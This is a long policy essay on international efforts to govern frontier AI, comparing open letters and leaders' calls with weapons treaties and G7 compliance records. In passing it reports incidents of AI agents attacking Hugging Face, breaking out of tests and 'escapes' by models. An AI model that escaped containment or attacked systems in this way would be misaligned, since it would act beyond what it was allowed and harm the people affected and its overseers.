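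The EU technology chief's argument that the Union is "well armed" still matters, because the EU is one of the few places with a law that covers these models. Foo's *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est «bien armée»* reports her saying that the AI Act applies to a model's whole life cycle and already provides for risk assessment and outside experts. In late August the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. About ten of the requests concerned safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work. So the Commission was pressing developers on independent evaluation before either the scientists or the heads of government asked for it.

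It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents that alarmed the scientists. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts are asking how far the Commission's powers extend. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Commission can reply that a developer's duty to manage risks covers the whole life of any model it later sells in Europe. That reading is reasonable, but it excludes models that a company only uses internally.

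Even if Virkkunen is right about her powers, the Act doesn't do everything the scientists wanted. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the Commission, but they have no general duty to tell the public, and the Act doesn't create an international register.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA notes his view that the incidents were mostly engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential risk, but does not give this as his reason for not signing. It would be an odd reason, since the signatories also blamed bad engineering. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them blaming "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Someone who holds LeCun's view could ask for better engineering and object only to the international body.

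If any government takes up the letter, Canada is a good candidate. The signatories named in Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* include Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a member of Prime Minister Mark Carney's advisory council on AI. They can make their case to officials without an open letter, so the letter's effect will be hard to isolate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also talked to other G7 ministers in September about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models, so a Canadian proposal for an international body would have begun before the letter.

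By early December, no government appeared to have adopted the rule on isolation or begun setting up the body. The register came closest to being endorsed on 23 November, when Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He had already welcomed the September call, which made a similar request.

### The Red Lines call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is easier to judge because it has a deadline. Its signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to make that agreement "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

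Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports that more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations signed the call. Ten of the signatories were Nobel laureates, and nine were former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Three research groups organised the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

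Staff of the leading developers also signed, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but the companies' chief executives did not. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) points out that Altman, Amodei and Musk had each signed an earlier public warning about AI, but that this one asked for binding rules.

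The campaign suggested examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. Robo Daily's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* reports that the uses it suggested banning included AI command of nuclear arsenals, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, the impersonation of people and social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct. Jackson adds examples of dangerous behaviour by the systems themselves, such as developing chemical weapons or copying themselves without human involvement.

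| Example | Use or behaviour | What governments had already done |
|---|---|---|
| AI in command of nuclear weapons | Use | Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use them |
| Social scoring | Use | The EU has banned it since February 2025 |
| Developing chemical weapons | Behaviour | A treaty in force since 1997 bans the weapons, but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do |
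| Self-copying | Behaviour | Ministers in Seoul named it as a sign of severe risk in 2024, without a binding rule |

Like most laws, a ban on a use of AI prohibits people from doing something, and a court can punish them if they do it anyway. Banning a behaviour of the AI system itself is harder. Nobody at OpenAI ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule against such attacks would have to impose requirements on the developer beforehand, such as a test the model must pass or a containment standard. Governments would then need to agree on capability thresholds, which they have repeatedly failed to do.

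Another obstacle to some of the proposed bans on uses of AI is that several governments already conduct mass surveillance and cyberattacks and do not want to stop. An agreement on nuclear command would probably be the quickest to reach, since the two most important parties have already accepted the principle.

The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Five weeks before it, in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres was still asking UN members to develop a framework for managing AI's risks, and he gave them another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit he was attending ended with its own call for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

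Governments also missed a less demanding timetable, which the campaigners might say was the one they had in mind. As Jackson describes it, some nations would draft red lines, scientists would publish standards for verifying them, and international forums would endorse them by 2026. Negotiations for a binding treaty would follow. This was more plausible than the timetable in the call itself, but governments endorsed no red lines at the New Delhi summit in February or at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. The leaders' call in September contained no prohibitions.

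American opposition is a large part of the explanation. The day after Trump's refusal at the UN in September 2026, Kratsios said there that the speed of AI's progress was no reason to constrain it with new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. But American opposition doesn't explain why the 20 governments behind the September call didn't agree on a single red line among themselves. They could have started with keeping AI out of nuclear command, which would require little of them because most have no nuclear weapons of their own.

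Although Amodei had not signed, he supported one of the proposed limits in September 2026, when he suggested to the Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already renounced such weapons by treaty, so the ban would change little unless it also required developers to build models that refuse to help.

The organisers cite the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. UN members tried and failed to negotiate a treaty against human cloning, and in 2005 settled for a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Many countries nevertheless forbid reproductive cloning in their own law, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists, so a red line can evidently hold without a treaty. This one is easier to hold because there is very little money in cloning people, whereas a company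 that stops short of a dangerous AI capability may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Self-improvement and moratoriums

In September 2026 AI Safety Connect and other civil society groups issued a statement on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect organises events on AI risk around UN meetings, and the Red Lines campaign had arranged to present its call at one of them a year earlier. The leaders' call, issued the same month as the statement, doesn't mention recursive self-improvement.

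By late November, the AI Security Institute had raised the topic in a letter to the British prime minister. The institute's staff study these systems themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, so officials did not need campaigners to alert them. No government has yet limited the use of AI for this research. The proposal closest to a limit was Amodei's request to Congress for a delay before companies use their newest models to train others.

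More than 60 organisations and experts have gone further and asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The countries that host the leading developers show no sign of wanting one.

### From the pause letter to the European Parliament

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*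 concludes that the letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry".

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a letter responding to the pause letter. They thought parts of it were alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They asked US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit on AI, and promised to put rules for the most powerful models into the Act.

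Sunak convened the summit at Bletchley that November. Among other reasons, he wanted to give Britain a leading role in AI, and there is no public evidence that he was acting on the Europeans' request. The letter probably made the idea more familiar, but somebody would probably have held such a summit without it.

The promise about the Act is easier to trace. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a version of the bill with duties for developers of large general-purpose models, and the final law kept rules of this kind, which Virkkunen now cites. The twelve members could keep this promise because they were helping to write the law, which is unusual for signatories of an open letter. But EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into their own draft in December 2022, before the pause letter and GPT-4, so the members probably affected how strict the rules were more than whether they existed.

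### The sentence that leaders quoted

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words (AIwire, *AI Researchers Issue Warning*, 2023). It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the most likely danger or the best remedy could all sign. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio and the American congressman Ted Lieu.

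The sentence calls for no particular action, so nobody can measure whether governments complied with it, but leaders did cite it. Von der Leyen read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, then proposed an international panel of experts on AI. Sunak quoted it on 26 October 2023 in the speech announcing Britain's AI safety institute.

Few other letters have left such clear evidence of attention at the highest level of government, but it is less clear how much they changed policy. Sunak's government had funded the institute's predecessor before the statement existed. He had also heard the concerns of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in person when he met them in London, six days before all three appeared as signatories. The statement seems to have given him an authoritative way to justify a policy he already favoured, which has some value to a politician who expects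 ridicule for talking about extinction.

In May 2024, twenty-five scientists wrote in *Science* that governments had done too little since the Bletchley summit to protect people from the risks of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

The Future of Life Institute made another appeal in October 2025. More than 1,000 people, including Steve Wozniak of Apple and the former American national security adviser Susan Rice, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Russell described this as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Governments did not impose the ban. Some developers slowed down in 2026, but they were reacting to escapes by their own models. Anthropic delayed for six weeks, more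 than three and a half years after the earlier request for a six-month pause.

### The British parliamentarians

By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of the British Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They warned in a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and reminded the Labour government that it had promised to legislate.

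A year later the government had still not introduced a bill. One reason is that 100 members are only about 7% of the two houses. Another is that the British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so its own backbenchers can rarely force it to legislate. The twelve Europeans were far fewer, but they sat on the committees that were drafting a law.

The campaign may have had more effect on the political agenda. In September 2026 parliament's human rights committee asked for a comprehensive AI bill, and Burnham has since made the subject a priority of his government. But his office did not cite the campaign among its reasons in November. The campaign's best chance of influence may come later, if a bill appears and ministers need votes for its stricter clauses.

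### Whom the warnings serve

Critics say such letters help the industry they warn about. A company that says its product could end civilisation also advertises the product's power, and if it asks for regulation early, it may get to shape the rules. The Decoder notes that some people in the field consider the warnings exaggerated or even strategic. LeCun has called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for describing the dangers of advanced AI while building it.

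The signatures give this charge some support. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the Red Lines call, which would have bound their companies. But the charge does not fit the Red Lines call itself, since a text written to please the industry would have attracted its chief executives. It fits the scientists' letter of October 2026 even less well, because that letter accuses developers of carelessness and calls for them to disconnect their products.

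A second complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI companies are already doing. TIME reported that critics on the left of the AI field argued this after the pause letter. Geoff Schaefer, then head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, took a milder view in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. He called the extinction statement "both accurate and overly alarmist" and regretted that people who worry about the long term and people who worry about the present had become opposing camps.

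Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that AI poses many urgent risks besides extinction and that society should deal with both kinds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of the complaint. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, they found that reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about ministries, where a small team working on loss of control has less time for wrongful benefit decisions.

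Later campaigners seem to have responded to the criticism. The Red Lines signatories warned of mass unemployment and the manipulation of children as well as engineered pandemics, and their launch statement mentioned recent suicides linked to chatbots. The wider range of concerns brought in human rights advocates who might not have signed a text about extinction. It also gave governments more to disagree about, because a state willing to ban AI from launching nuclear missiles may refuse to discuss how it watches its own citizens.

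## Declarations on weapons, and which of them became treaties

Støre had launched a call of this kind before, and it led to a treaty. In February 2007, as Norway's foreign minister, he opened a conference in Oslo on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Fifteen months later, governments adopted a convention banning them.

The September 2026 call rests on the hope that a group of willing states can start an effort that the great powers will join later. The history of arms control mostly supports the idea that willing states can start one. But the United States, Russia and China have still not joined the cluster munitions treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The cluster munitions ban still changed how some powerful armies fight, and for a while it probably restrained a country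 that never signed it.

### From Oslo to Dublin

Many of the small explosives, called submunitions, fail to go off on landing and stay dangerous for years. The Acronym Institute recounts that people had raised concerns about this since the 1960s, but diplomats made almost no progress until late 2006. The usual forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a decision. In November 2006 the members failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited interested governments to Oslo instead.

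Forty-six of the 49 countries at a meeting on cluster bombs adopted a declaration calling for a ban, according to Mail & Guardian's *Forty-six nations call for cluster-bomb ban* (2007). The other three, Poland, Romania and Japan, did not approve the text. The United States, Russia, Israel and China did not attend. An American spokesman told reporters that the weapons had "a place and a use in military inventories", according to Swissinfo.

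In the *Oslo Declaration* (2007), states at the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions committed themselves to "conclude by 2008 a legally binding international instrument". Under it, states could no longer make, store, use or pass on any cluster munitions that did "unacceptable harm to civilians". It would also set up help for survivors and for clearing contaminated land. The declaration was no more binding than the September 2026 call, but its signatories promised to act themselves, and anyone could check at the end of 2008 whether they had.

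The declaration was vague about which weapons caused "unacceptable" harm, so it could attract governments such as Britain's, which hoped to keep some of its own weapons. Diplomats then met in Lima in May 2007, Vienna in December, Wellington in February 2008 and Dublin in May, and much of the argument was about exemptions. Campaigners put the burden of proof on the states that wanted them. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging governments to demonstrate conclusively that a given weapon was accurate and reliable enough. It also cites findings by the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid that a quarter of submunitions built to destroy themselves had not worked as intended, which weakened the most obvious case for an exemption.

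In the last days of the Dublin conference, Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, gave up his country's remaining cluster munitions. The conference adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December, the last month before the deadline.

Few non-binding texts are as clearly linked to a later treaty as the Oslo Declaration. The CCW, which works by consensus, had just failed to act, so the treaty wasn't already on its way. The treaty's preamble, in the text published by the UK government, also reaffirms the declaration and its deadline. In November 2007 even the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, which the Acronym Institute thinks they would probably not have done without the rival talks.

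But the rival talks later worked against the CCW. In 2011 its members considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. The United States pushed for the protocol, which would have covered a large part of the American stock. About fifty states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, refused because they thought it would make the newer weapons legitimate again. They may have been right, but their refusal also blocked the only rule on cluster munitions that the United States was then prepared to accept.

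### Inside and outside the cluster munitions treaty

The treaty has 112 members, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Most never had the weapons, so the 42 that declared stocks are a better test of the treaty's effect. By 2023 they had destroyed all their stocks, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

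Britain is perhaps the best example. Britain and the United States used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Since joining the treaty, Britain has fought in Libya, Iraq and Syria without using them. Precision weapons had made that easier, but until the last week of the Dublin negotiations, Britain had wanted to keep some cluster munitions.

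The American record is more mixed. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon decided that from 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1% of their submunitions unexploded. It had set the same target for new weapons in 2001, so the treaty was at most part of the reason. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop production, after Washington had held up sales to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths in Yemen. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. The stigma seems to have influenced American policy much less once the weapons became useful to Washington.

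Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 the year before, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026). All but 136 of the casualties were in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) ranks the total as the third-highest annual toll on record. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapons in the year to mid-2026, and none of them is a member of the treaty. Researchers found evidence of production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania, which had refused to approve the Oslo declaration in 2007. Japan, the only other country to refuse, joined the treaty two years later.

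Fewer states are also joining the treaty, as its 2026 review acknowledges (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), and Lithuania left on 6 March 2025. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, but Lithuania did not reverse it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said at the time that no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Within a year, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, had left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland, Norway's partner in the September call, adopted the Oslo Declaration in 2007 but never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

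These governments gave up weapons more easily when they didn't expect to need them. That is discouraging for any plan to limit frontier AI, which many governments expect to need more every year.

### The Humanitarian Pledge and the nuclear ban

Austria's Humanitarian Pledge became a treaty, although it specified neither a treaty nor a date. Austria issued it in December 2014, at the end of a conference in Vienna on what nuclear explosions do to people, and promised to work to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. In the end, 127 states endorsed the pledge.

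The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, set the timetable for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In December 2016 it voted to hold negotiations the following year, and on 7 July 2017 negotiators adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands cast the vote against and Singapore abstained, and both later signed the September call on AI. The treaty forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, explains in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

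The pledge is harder to credit with its treaty than the Oslo Declaration is with its own. Norway and Mexico had each hosted an earlier conference on the same subject, and the Mexican chairman had already called for binding rules in February 2014. The pledge was mainly useful for showing how many governments were ready for a treaty, so supporters knew they would win a vote. As a NATO member relying on American nuclear weapons for its defence, Norway neither endorsed the pledge nor joined the treaty.

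None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. All nine also boycotted its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. By then 75 countries had ratified the treaty and another 26 had signed it, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The members asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control and warned about putting AI into command and early-warning systems.

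Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had affected the nuclear powers anyway. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded compensation for people harmed by its own. The timing is consistent with her claim, but veterans and test victims in both countries had campaigned for decades, and France has had a compensation law since 2010. These measures also don't limit the weapons themselves. The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* reports that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and in March 2026 Macron announced that France would build more.

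Supporters can fairly answer that the treaty has been in force for less than six years and that it helps the victims of nuclear tests. The conference agreed on a UN programme to match affected communities with offers of money. But so far the treaty binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons when they joined.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with a meeting in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed that meeting's text. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the 2026 text was the first in the series that neither country supported.

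| Text | Date | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration led by the United States | 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
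| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The number of countries that have signed the A Coruña declaration has grown since the summit in Spain. On the day, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 later that month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. Thirteen of the 20 countries behind the September call are on that list, including Finland and Norway.

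The signatories agreed to 20 principles, including that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries wary of signing anything together, so the governments that left may not have done so because the text became more specific. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the underlying problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want limits on military AI but don't want to limit themselves while an opponent goes ahead. A declaration without verification doesn't solve this, because no signatory can check whether the others are complying.

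RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any successor should do more than produce another document. That seems right. The organisers never set a date for negotiating a treaty, and after three texts in three years they had fewer supporters than after the first.

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which was narrower in purpose, at The Hague in February 2023 and invited other governments to endorse a revised version that November. Endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Being able to switch a system off is control in the strict sense, and an army can adopt this measure on its own. The revised version left out the February version's provision for human control over decisions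 to use nuclear weapons. Neither China nor Russia endorsed the declaration.

### Nuclear command and the Biden-Xi statement

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was one sentence long and included no procedure for checking it. It is still the clearest case of the two leading AI powers agreeing to keep something under human control. American officials had pressed Beijing directly, and no group of smaller states had brought the agreement about. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so China was accepting a position they already held.

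Agreement was also easier because it cost so little. Neither president wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

A year later the General Assembly tried to widen the idea with a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The three Western powers may still have been keeping their promises, which concerned decisions about nuclear weapons. The resolution covered the whole system behind those decisions, where they may already want to use AI. But the vote shows how quickly nuclear powers can withdraw their support when others extend a principle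 they have accepted.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed limiting such weapons for more than a decade, and large majorities of countries at the UN want some limits.

States vote first in the First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. In the committee's first vote on autonomous weapons, in 2023, 164 states were in favour, 5 were against and 8 abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that support fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. It rose to 163 in the latest vote, in October 2026, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution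 on autonomous weapons*.

The full Assembly's most recent complete result is from 1 December 2025, when 164 states voted in favour, 6 voted against and 7 abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The resolution asked CCW members to "work towards completing" the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It was easy to vote for because it did not require anyone to begin negotiating.

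The CCW held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed at least starting to negotiate one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after an all-night session, the 128 parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nakamitsu considered the outcome a significant achievement because a binding treaty was still possible.

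Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks from the first day. The United States was more cooperative but did not want a binding treaty. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reported that the United States had suggested in October that negotiations should take five years, while campaigners wanted them to take one year.

Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian's account, reports that China was willing to support a new protocol, while Germany and Türkiye were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Two months earlier, in September, the German and Turkish governments had signed a call saying that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They may see non-binding rules as the best way to include Washington, or they may want to avoid restricting their own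 weapons industries. Signing the call did not lead them to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, the form of AI closest to having one.

CCW members have not banned or restricted another kind of weapon in about thirty years. Supporters of a cluster munitions ban left the forum in 2007 because progress there was already so slow. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and they have far more votes than Norway had when it invited countries to negotiate the cluster munitions ban. But the countries furthest ahead with autonomous weapons, whose conduct matters most, would probably stay away.

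### Copying Oslo for frontier AI

Unlike the Oslo Declaration, the September call has no deadline. Adding one would be easy, but a deadline works best when the people who set it can also meet it. The 46 states in Oslo could finish a treaty by agreeing among themselves. Guterres proposed a 2026 deadline for autonomous weapons, and the Red Lines campaigners proposed the same year for AI in general, but neither could make governments negotiate.

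A negotiating calendar would be almost as easy to copy. Within fifteen months of the Oslo conference, governments had held four more, each with a host, an agenda and a draft text. The leaders' online meeting of 28 October 2026 could have been the first in such a series, but the initiators do not appear to have announced a date for negotiations.

Frontier models are much harder to define than cluster munitions, because the category changes whenever a developer releases a better model. Under the 2008 treaty, a cluster munition releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, with exceptions for a few weapons that carry fewer than ten and meet further technical conditions. An officer with a weapon's specifications can decide whether the ban covers it, and the answer will be the same in twenty years.

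Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by measuring the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This kind of threshold is easy to write into a treaty, but it becomes outdated quickly because developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing. Somebody would have to keep revising it, so a treaty on frontier AI would have to delegate more than the ban on cluster munitions did.

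Negotiators on autonomous weapons have shown that progress on definitions is possible, though slow. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining those weapons in September 2026. For frontier AI, it might be quicker to define a dangerous practice, such as testing a system's hacking abilities on internet-connected machines, than to define a type of model.

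Frontier AI also has organised campaigners, and they are more famous than those who campaigned against cluster munitions, but they lack independent evidence. A clearance team in Lebanon could count unexploded submunitions in a field without asking the manufacturer, and survivors could tell diplomats what had happened to them. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. Shared incident reports would give campaigners and small governments more evidence to support their arguments, so the September call's request for them may matter more than its modest wording suggests.

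A government could also, at least in principle, reverse the burden of proof by refusing to let a model on its market until the developer had shown that its safeguards work, much as campaigners told states in 2008 to prove that their weapons were reliable. AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, in its letter to Burnham, would help such a government. But the states that wanted exemptions in Dublin had a reason to accept the demand, because they also wanted to join the treaty. American and Chinese developers have no comparable reason unless refusing would lose them customers.

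The largest difference is that the members of the cluster munitions treaty owned well over a million of the weapons and could reduce the danger by destroying them. The September signatories have no leading frontier models to restrain, which puts them closer to the 75 members of the nuclear ban. Their one advantage over those countries is that they buy what the leading developers sell. Textron's exit shows that trouble with foreign sales can end production in a country outside a treaty, although cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business and the American government itself had held up the sales.

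Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a breach of an AI agreement. The cluster munitions treaty has no inspectorate and relies mostly on members' own reports and on campaigners who investigate attacks. This is workable because the weapons leave fragments and unexploded submunitions behind. A company could train a forbidden model in an ordinary data centre and use it internally without leaving physical evidence for campaigners to find.

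At the 2007 conference, Steve Goose, a campaigner at Human Rights Watch, defended the value of a treaty without the great powers. He told CBS News that the landmine treaty had been concluded without the United States, Russia and China, and that the major powers had stopped deploying landmines anyway. His claim about deployment was too optimistic even then, since the Bush administration had reasserted its right to use landmines, and Russia has since laid them across much of Ukraine. But a treaty among willing governments was realistic, and Støre achieved one by leaving a forum where any government could block an agreement. For AI, he is looking to the G7 and the G20, where any member can do the same because both work by consensus.

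## Studies of whether non-binding statements change national policy

The weapons declarations are only a few cases, and people remember Oslo partly because it worked. To find out how often such texts change policy, researchers have graded governments on how well they kept their summit promises, compared countries that signed an agreement with those that did not, and traced phrases from international documents into national law.

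### How researchers in Toronto grade summit promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members kept their leaders' promises. A sister group does the same for the G20. Their reports are the largest collections of scores on how well governments keep non-binding promises like those they make about AI.

After each summit, analysts list every promise, choose a few, and search public documents and news reports for what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The analysts average the grades into a score S and convert it to a percentage with P = 50 × (S + 1).

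At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, for example, the leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. S is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, and P is 87.5, which the group rounds to 88%.

The percentages are easy to misread, because a government that starts work on every promise but completes none scores 50%. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of 80% for 20 of the summit's 148 promises. Of the 160 grades behind that average, 106 (about two-thirds) are for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure. The averages for the previous four summits were between 90% and 96%. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives a lower average for the G20,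 70% for 13 of the 174 promises made in Rio.

Scores for promises about AI are mostly higher. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, calculates an average of 92% for the G7's AI promises, compared with 78% for all subjects since the scoring began, but the AI average is based on only four promises. The table includes three of those four, later scores, and one score from the G20.

| Summit | What leaders promised on AI | Average score |
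|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | Retrain workers, including those at risk of being left out | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance their work on AI | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a "human centric" approach | 94% |
| G20, 2023 | Work together to promote international cooperation on AI | 100% |
| G7, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
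| G7, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for smaller firms | 88% |
| G7, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure energy systems | 88% |

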